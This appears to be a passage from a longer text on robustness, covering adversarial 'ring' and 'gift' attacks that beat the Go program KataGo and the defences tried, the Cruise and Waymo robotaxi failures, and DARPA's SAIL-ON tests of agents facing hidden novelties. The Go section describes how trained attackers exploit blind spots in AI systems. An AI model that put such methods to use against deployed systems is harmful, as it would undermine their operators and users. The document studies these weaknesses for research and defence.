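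The immune system can also lose diversity. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models ageing as the gradual replacement of naive cells, which have not yet met an infection, by memory cells specialised for past ones. The body becomes better protected against common infections but more vulnerable to rare ones. In the model, overspecialisation alone causes this change, even if no cells wear out.

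Diversify-and-filter also requires that some failures be tolerable. A company with a thousand delivery robots could run fifty different policies and drop those that fail, although each failure might destroy a robot or injure a pedestrian. A city with one power grid cannot learn this way which design would have survived.

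## Go programs defended against a known attack

A lost game of Go uses only a little electricity, so a Go program, unlike a power grid, can fail millions of times in training and learn from each loss. Go is also a closed world, like ordinary chess.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end.

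### Learning only from its own games

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began to attack it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. With 64 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any human.

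KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its suggested moves get closer to those the search chose, and its predicted results closer to the actual ones. The network trains only on positions that arise in these games, and even millions of games cover almost none of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions.

This does little harm when a new position resembles familiar ones. But suppose two friends learn tennis only from each other, and neither plays drop shots. Both may become excellent players without ever running forward to reach one, and more matches between them will not reveal this weakness.

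In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops well short of this ideal.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

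Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few stray stones in KataGo's territory cancelled its points there. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

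They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

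This attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched KataGo, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million, although the last two figures come from 50 games each. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacker needed about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it loses to amateurs.

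People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat any opponent. Other players used the ring against several other leading programs.

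### Counting round in a circle

Wu explained the weakness in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, each stone can add its own liberties to the total from the stone on one side and pass the sum to the stone on the other. This works for a line of stones, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and keep growing, so a ring with five liberties might be counted as having ten or fifteen and look safe when it is close to capture.

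Wu supported this by editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. He guessed that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated way of counting. He was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation.

### Three defences

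From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For each one, they trained new attackers against the finished program, as a real opponent could.

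Tseng and colleagues first tested Wu's own defence, in the KataGo network of December 2023. The network never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games against it at 4,096 search visits per move. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training, and by May 2024 the retrained attacker was winning 3 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent.

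The second defence was an arms race. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, which then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, trained against the finished version, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the network it had started from beat it in 66 per cent of games.

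The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which every point can exchange information directly with every other. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top human players. The original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design, with its neighbour-to-neighbour counting, cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

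| Defended program | Losses to earlier attackers | Losses to a new attacker at 65,536 visits | New attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few per cent | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and the total includes the compute used to train the original attacker. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

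All these new attackers used rings, with differences that hardly matter to a person. An amateur can defend against each one by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. The networks had trained on many rings without learning this general defense. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, pointed out that rings differ in size, in the state of the group inside, in the number of liberties and in much else. Ten such yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring, and self-play produces too few rings of any kind.

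Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. Their "gift" attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. KataGo gave away two stones when it needed to capture one back, but the rules forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier position. The network receives the rules as part of its input, but Wu found that its estimates in these positions didn't change with the version of the repetition rule he set. The rule almost never changes which move is right, and the same shape is usually harmless.

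More search helped against the gift attack, because looking two or three moves ahead reveals the mistake. Spare thinking time is a form of slack that can correct errors nobody has identified. More search helped less against the ring attacks, where the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits, a thousand times what KataGo needs to outplay people.

### Programs since 2024

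Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a purely convolutional network and a mixed one with some transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original attacker, from openings with a ring already on the board. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70 per cent of its games and the mixed one in 24 per cent. This is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and new attackers defeated the other defences.

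KataGo itself moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is encouraging for ordinary games, but the earlier transformer also played well until an attacker trained against it.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one (Kang, 2026, *Shin Jin-seo's Comeback Win over KataGo*). Shin began with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo*, in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), described his second game as a conventional plan to shrink the contested area early and protect the lead. Shin thus needed a two-stone start to win by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine could use the ring to win from nine stones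 behind.

### Is the gap permanent?

These results fit the view that a defence covers only the attack its designers had in mind. The Go defences covered even less, since they were designed against rings in general but held only against rings like those in the training.

The competing view is that the gaps come from a particular way of training and will shrink as it improves. Tseng and colleagues themselves suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that play as it does. Some results support this view. After the nine rounds, an attacker from outside the arms race won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so KataGo had become harder to beat. Defending against any one fixed attack also takes little computing. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of generating attacks might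 let a program train on enough of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

Nobody has shown that these ideas close the gap in Go. The May 2024 network did worse against its new attacker than the December 2023 network had against its own, despite more training on rings. For the methods tried so far, the evidence favors the narrow view, but future methods may not all fail in the same way.

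Image classifiers, networks that label what a picture shows, give more mixed results. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers trained on one kind of distorted picture did better than people on that distortion but very badly on others. For example, training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare them for noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount. But in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that carefully tuned training with random noise carried over well to kinds of distortion the networks had not trained on. How well a defence works against new distortions therefore depends partly on how well engineers carry it out. Neither study included an opponent searching for the most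 harmful distortion.

### An opponent who searches and a world that does not

Wu estimates that the ring would make KataGo lose at most about one ordinary game in a thousand. KataGo lost 97 games in a hundred to the same flaw when its opponent built rings on purpose. A flaw's frequency matters when nothing steers events towards it, but an attacker can make a rare position happen in every game.

Repairing flaws also protects a program less against an attacker than in ordinary play. Suppose a program has 100 separate flaws, each of which loses it one ordinary game in 1,000, or about 10 per cent of its games in total. Repairing 99 of them cuts those losses to 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who meets a repaired flaw starts looking for another, and one who finds the last flaw can still win almost every game, although finding it may now take much longer.

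A real opponent resembles the imaginary one in robust planning, except that it is not confined to a set that the designers chose. It still has limits, though. Wang and colleagues' attacker could make only legal moves, and it needed a lot of computing and a copy of KataGo's network to query. Events in the world can make a planner fail without any such access, and they can change the rules, for example by closing a detour that the planner's model treats as always open.

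Repetition alone can also expose a rare flaw. A flaw that appears once in 1,000 games will appear about 1,000 times in a million games. The designers of a widely used system therefore cannot ignore rare cases just because nobody is looking for them.

When nobody is trying to cause losses, a large random sample of ordinary conditions gives a fair estimate of them, as long as conditions stay the same. To estimate losses to an attacker, testers have to finish the defence and then train a new attacker against it, because success against old attacks is little evidence of success against new ones. An opponent whose play changes in a way the testers fixed beforehand, as in some of the surprises in SAIL-ON, tests how an agent copes with change but not how it withstands a search for its weak points.

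## Robotaxis in situations outside their design

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, seldom meets an opponent who searches for its weak points, but unlike a Go program, it has no rules that limit what can happen to it. Its developers cannot list every event that could happen on a city street, so they also prepare the car for events they have not listed.

Robotaxi companies can limit where and when their cars drive. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as one part of a city, certain types of road and certain weather. A company that leaves snow out of the domain can keep its cars in the depot when snow falls. This precaution helps less against a power cut or a fallen pedestrian, because either can occur on a road the cars use every day.

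If something goes wrong on the road, the software can carry out a fallback manoeuvre to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of the way of traffic. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, graded faults by how well the car could still drive. A car finished its shift with the mildest faults, pulled over with a more serious one, and stopped quickly in its lane with the worst.

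Remote staff are a further safeguard. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when their software is unsure. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents answer these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The agents are a form of slack, like the spare minutes in the delivery robot's timetable, because they can deal with situations that nobody foresaw.

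### The collision at Fifth and Market

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against a red pedestrian signal. She had passed in front of a driverless Cruise car and paused in the next lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which also hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

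Cruise (2024) paid for an investigation of the accident and filed it with California's utilities regulator, including a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published annex is heavily redacted. The remaining text still allows a detailed reconstruction. The table gives times from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

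| Seconds | On the street | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph | Tracks both, and predicts that neither will enter the car's path |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | Has begun to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The car is travelling at about 19 mph | Detects that something occupies the space ahead, then brakes and steers right |
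| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a collision on the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Does not accept this as a place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, reaching 7.7 mph | Carries out a manoeuvre to pull over |
| 5.8 | The car is still dragging her | Detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it used these paths only to check whether either would cross the car's own route, and did not account for what might happen if they collided.

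Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. Drivers typically take between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

Cruise's designers had prepared for collisions with pedestrians. The software chose a response according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. The software determined the side of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and chose the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane.

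The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, despite the mistake about the side.

A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car finally stopped because the software found that the left rear wheel had turned a different amount from the others, which it treats as a vehicle fault. This check had nothing to do with pedestrians. It worked, although several seconds too late, because it responds to a wheel mismatch whatever the cause.

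Exponent notes that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

### What pulling over takes for granted

Pulling over is usually sensible, since another vehicle may hit a car standing in traffic. But it is safe only if nobody is under or close to the car and the software can locate the road's edge. In October 2023, the correct response was to stop and stay put. The designers had included that option, but the software misidentified the situation and pulled over instead.

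A fallback is needed most when the software has misinterpreted its surroundings, but this one relied on the same tracking and map that had led to the car's mistake. A more independent fallback would need to use information from another source, as the wheel check did.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. After about three weeks of searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

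The fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 5 to 40 per cent, so a trial of the same length would probably have missed the defect. A fleet that drove 100 million miles could expect one to ten such collisions.

Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision. A human driver had caused the accident, as Cruise emphasised, and it was the first in which one of the company's cars had injured a pedestrian, but neither fact excuses the car's second movement. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they showed regulators a video of the accident. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later.

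A Waymo car behaved differently after it hit a child in Santa Monica, coming to rest in its lane almost immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The case was easier because the child had only minor injuries and had walked away from the car, but it shows that a company can leave the decision to move again to a person.

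### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

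Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go. Waymo adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts than this one. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that its cars began to meet dark signals at about noon and had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still, some of them at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

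Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of them. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

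At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Such a reserve can seem ample and then run out. Suppose, using invented rates, that all 70 operators are on duty, each answer takes half a minute, and each car normally sends one question an hour. The operators can then answer 140 questions a minute but receive only 50, so nearly two thirds of their capacity is spare.

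Suppose each car in a blackout sends the operators a question every five minutes. With 400 cars in the blackout, about 123 questions arrive each minute and the operators keep up. With 829, about 200 arrive each minute and a queue forms. The queue stops growing only because a waiting car sends no new questions. By then each answer takes about three minutes to arrive, even for a car in Phoenix, where the lights work, and about 300 of the 829 cars are standing still at any moment.

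Remote staff can support many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time, but the power cut made hundreds of them need it at once. Knight's fire insurance has the same weakness, since an insurer that covers only one city can go bankrupt if the whole city burns.

The blackout also left Waymo and the city's emergency services with less spare capacity. Waymo's facilities lost power, so it had begun recalling cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. The city's emergency dispatchers received about 40 per cent more calls than usual. When Waymo's staff could not keep up, part of their work fell to these already busier emergency workers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance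 by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another that blocked the way to the burning substation.

SFMTA concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also rejects the idea that the event was unforeseeable, because San Francisco, which burned after the 1906 earthquake, expects disasters. Emergency dispatchers had also struggled to get help through Waymo's hotline in June 2025. Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge. Both descriptions are partly right. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and a large blackout was foreseeable, but the confirmation system still depended on an unstated assumption that requests would not all arrive at once. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

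Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This saves operators time, but they also check fewer of the software's decisions. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved staffing for large incidents, without giving numbers. A state law now requires companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

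### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB describes an error in Austin, Texas, that extra staff would not have prevented. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's software had detected its own uncertainty, stopped the car and requested help, as its designers intended. This fallback depended on the person answering to see the situation correctly. Human drivers at the scene did no better. Six vehicles in total passed the stopped bus.

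### One update for every car

A robotaxi company can study one car's mistake and change the software in every car before the others make it, whereas a human driver can pass on what they learn from a mistake to few others. US companies report such fixes as safety recalls, although the cars often receive the new software without visiting a workshop. On 20 April 2026, for example, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, then listed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow a car down and then let it drive into standing water.

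The cars rely on their developers to work out what went wrong, though, and the developers' diagnosis can be incomplete, as in the case of Austin's school buses. Waymo said it had finished installing a correction by 17 November 2025, two months before the agent's wrong answer. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says the regulator began examining this correction in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

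Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. The company identified at least 13 cases in April and May 2026 of its cars entering closed sections, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco (The American Bazaar, 2026). According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may enter these zones because the software fails to recognise them or puts too much weight on avoiding other hazards. In the second case, protecting the car against one danger exposes it to another, as in the optimised forest.

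Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, in effect shrinking the operating domain. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) reports that it began updating the software on 16 June. But in November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Days earlier, California had barred Waymo's cars from state freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

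Shared software also spreads errors. Cruise recalled 950 copies of its software and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cars that run the same program all have the same weak point, unlike the varied organisms in diversify-and-filter.

### Compared with human drivers

Waymo said at the March hearing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. The figure is the company's own, but a difference that large is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road while developers correct their mistakes. Stopping them until they could handle every surprise would also lead to injuries.

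Crash rates do not measure all the harm robotaxis can cause in a blackout. They leave out ambulance delays, and because large power cuts are rare, even very poor performance in one would barely change an average over many ordinary miles. Stalled cars in a disaster also block many streets at once, whereas crashes on ordinary days are mostly separate events that hospitals can absorb.

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars shut down again during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked state regulators to require companies to show through testing and exercises that they can handle major events before launching or expanding a service. EVwire quotes his slogan, "Prove it before you deploy it." Such exercises could reveal a shortage of remote staff or an unanswered hotline. But if companies know the scenario beforehand, they can prepare for it, and a good result would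 show little about how their cars handle unexpected situations.

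## SAIL-ON, a programme to test agents on surprises hidden from their designers

DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised a programme around keeping test scenarios secret from the people who design the systems being tested. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the agency requested software that generates novelties and agents that can handle them. The novelties could violate assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions.

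DARPA complained that the researchers who developed a system often also created the novelties used to test it. Suppose a researcher plans to test a chess program on a board with nine columns. While writing the program, she will probably make it count the columns instead of assuming eight, even without meaning to cheat. The program then passes her test, but she still doesn't know what it would do after a change she hadn't thought of.

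The call also criticised earlier methods. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, were brittle and expensive to update. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and the poker program Libratus trained on huge numbers of games in which the rules never changed. Self-driving cars handled new situations only after developers had retrained them on many miles of driving that included such situations.

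DARPA created SAIL-ON for military reasons. It expected the armed forces to use AI widely, and its *SAIL-ON* page gives an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as examples of what troops face.

### Ten agent teams and six evaluation teams

The programme ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, report that ten teams designed agents and six designed the tests. A firewall separated the two groups, so the agent designers did not know which novelties their agents would meet. DARPA let organisations bid for both kinds of work, but they had to explain how they would prevent their tests from giving their own agents an advantage. They could, for example, stop information passing between their two groups, or use only other teams' tests.

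DARPA also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to succeed by tuning an agent to one game. The interactive domains were Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, the slingshot game Angry Birds, and CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In the perceptual domains, agents recognised images or activities. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle every type of novelty in three domains and in a separate domain with military relevance.

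For the military test, DARPA planned to choose an application after a government team had compared the candidates. The team would then build a novelty generator for that application and test the agents there. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, many of them at US Navy laboratories, worked on matching possible military surprises to the programme's general types of novelty, so that agents could be measured in military settings with the same techniques as in the laboratory (*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, 2023).

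### Eight types of novelty

The teams revised their list of types several times. Holder and colleagues give the final version, with examples from chess:

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time over each move |
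| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How behaviour affects several things at once | Capturing an opponent's piece removes the agent's piece |
| Environment | Conditions that belong to no particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
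| Events | Changes that nobody directly brings about | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The type of a novelty doesn't show how much harm it will do. A slower opponent or a new opening would hardly affect a strong chess program. But if captured pieces returned to the board, the program's whole basis for deciding when to exchange pieces would be wrong.

### A trial in Monopoly

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how the Monopoly tests worked early in the programme. In one example, an agent plays 40 games in a row against three opponents with fixed strategies. The first nine games follow the ordinary rules. From the tenth on, the evaluators make the same kind of change at the start of every game. The agent's designers don't know what the change is or when it will come, and they can't stop to retrain the agent.

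In Monopoly, for example, the evaluators might give Boardwalk, the most expensive property, a colour of its own. Boardwalk normally shares its colour with Park Place, and a player must own every property of a colour before building houses there. Houses raise the rent steeply. After the change, whoever buys Boardwalk can build on it at once. An agent that notices can exploit this, while one that doesn't may keep bargaining for Park Place.

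Other changes are harder to spot. A loaded die looks normal, and a player can detect it only from the pattern of many rolls. A third die is easy to notice, but its consequences are less obvious. The lowest roll is now three, so a player on Park Place can no longer land on Boardwalk, two squares ahead. Neighbouring properties of one colour also earn less rent because a visitor is less likely to land on two of them in a row.

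Spare resources sometimes help too. In a demonstration, Kejriwal and Thomas let users stretch each of the two tax squares to cover five squares, so a player could pay tax several times on one trip round the board. An agent that kept spare cash for any reason would be better able to survive this.

The agent signals when it is confident that something has changed. Its results usually fall after the change and, if it adapts, recover. For comparison, the evaluators run the same kind of trial with a baseline agent that is among the best available for the ordinary game but cannot adapt. Because the dice add luck, they repeat the trials many times and vary which game the change arrives in.

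### Scoring detection

The programme evaluated detection and reaction as separate tasks, as Pinto, Renz and colleagues had proposed. It counted a trial as correctly detected if the agent signalled a change only after it had happened. Suppose an agent raises a false alarm in 10 of 100 trials, signals correctly in 60 and never signals in the other 30. Its share of correctly detected trials is 0.6, and its false-positive rate is 0.1. The third measure, the average number of games between the change and the signal, uses only the 60 correct trials.

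A more sensitive agent may detect more changes but also raise more false alarms. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each ordinary game, it will raise at least one in about 18 per cent of trials that begin with 20 ordinary games. The average detection delay can also mislead on its own. An agent that signals only when a third die appears on the table will seem very quick, because the trials in which it missed a loaded die don't count towards its average.

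### Scoring performance

For reaction, the programme compared the agent with the baseline in two ways. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) uses only results from after the change:

PTI = agent's performance / (agent's performance + baseline's performance)

If the baseline wins 60 per cent of its games before the change and 30 per cent after it, and the agent wins 45 per cent after it, NRP is 45/60 = 0.75 and PTI is 45/(45 + 30) = 0.6. The agent wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change, and more often than the baseline does after it. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the two did equally well after the change.

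Neither ratio is enough alone, as some invented cases make clear:

| Case | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A more damaging change | 60% | 10% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| A harmless change | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A stronger player that never adapts | 60% | 30% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.67 |

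The agent in the last row won 80 per cent of its games before the change, then lost a quarter of that win rate and never recovered. It still has the best pair of scores in the table because NRP compares its later results with the baseline's results from before the change, not with its own.

To separate skill from adaptation, the programme also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the games after the change, and PTI for both the first tenth and the last. If the agent in the first row wins 30 per cent of the early games and 60 per cent of the late ones, while the baseline stays at 30 per cent, its PTI rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The agent that never adapts has a PTI of 0.67 in both periods. These shorter measures need many repetitions, because a tenth of 80 games is only eight, and luck alone typically shifts a win rate over eight games by about 18 percentage points. Over 100 trials, the typical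 error falls to about 2 points.

NRP can exceed 1 because a change can create opportunities, as Boardwalk's new colour does. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* goes further, arguing that a fully developed system should get better under shocks, whereas others aim only to withstand them.

### Three theories of novelty

DARPA also wanted a theory that would define and measure novelty in any domain. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, imagines an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a new region. Unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers there, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent wear down its batteries. Langley describes an environment by its layout in space and time, the things and agents in it, the processes that change them, and the constraints on what can happen. He treats a novelty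 as a transformation of any of these. He suggests testing whether agents recover more easily from new kinds of object than from new processes.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty by comparison with experience. A state of the world w is novel if

min over past states e of D(e, w) > δ

Here D measures how much two states differ for the task, and δ is the largest difference at which they still count as the same. They apply similar tests to the agent's observations and consider the agent's own verdict separately. Something can be novel in the world, in the observations or in the agent's verdict without being novel in the other two. The novelty is imperceptible if a hidden part of the world changes without affecting any observation, and false if a transmission fault makes a familiar scene look strange.

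They tested the theory on CartPole. Their agent chose each push by simulating one step ahead, using fixed values for gravity, pole length and other parameters. When they changed gravity or the pole's length in the world but not in the agent's simulation, the agent did just as well. A steady sideways force on the cart hurt its performance, and a stronger force hurt it more. This is probably because a pole tipping left calls for a push to the left under almost any gravity, whereas a sideways force can change which push is right.

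Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, argue that defining novelty by an agent's experience makes agents hard to compare, because two agents with different histories never face quite the same novelty. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. For example, replacing a European roulette wheel with an American one is a novelty even for a player who has seen both.

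Their theory covers changes to how an environment works, such as a limit on the total force available to push the cart, and to how its starting situations and scores are determined. From these they built a formal test for each of the programme's eight types. They concede that the same change can fall under different types depending on how someone describes the environment. Their language also can't express a change in what an agent can observe, such as a robot losing satellite positioning. That is a serious gap for military use, where such losses are likely.

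### How hard is a surprise?

None of these theories predicts how difficult a novelty will be. Without such predictions, an agent's average score depends heavily on which novelties the evaluators happened to pick, and scores from different domains are hard to compare.

The teams graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, but agents did not always do worse on the harder ones. The Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) won about 75 per cent of its games under "easy" changes of representation and 82 per cent under "hard" ones.

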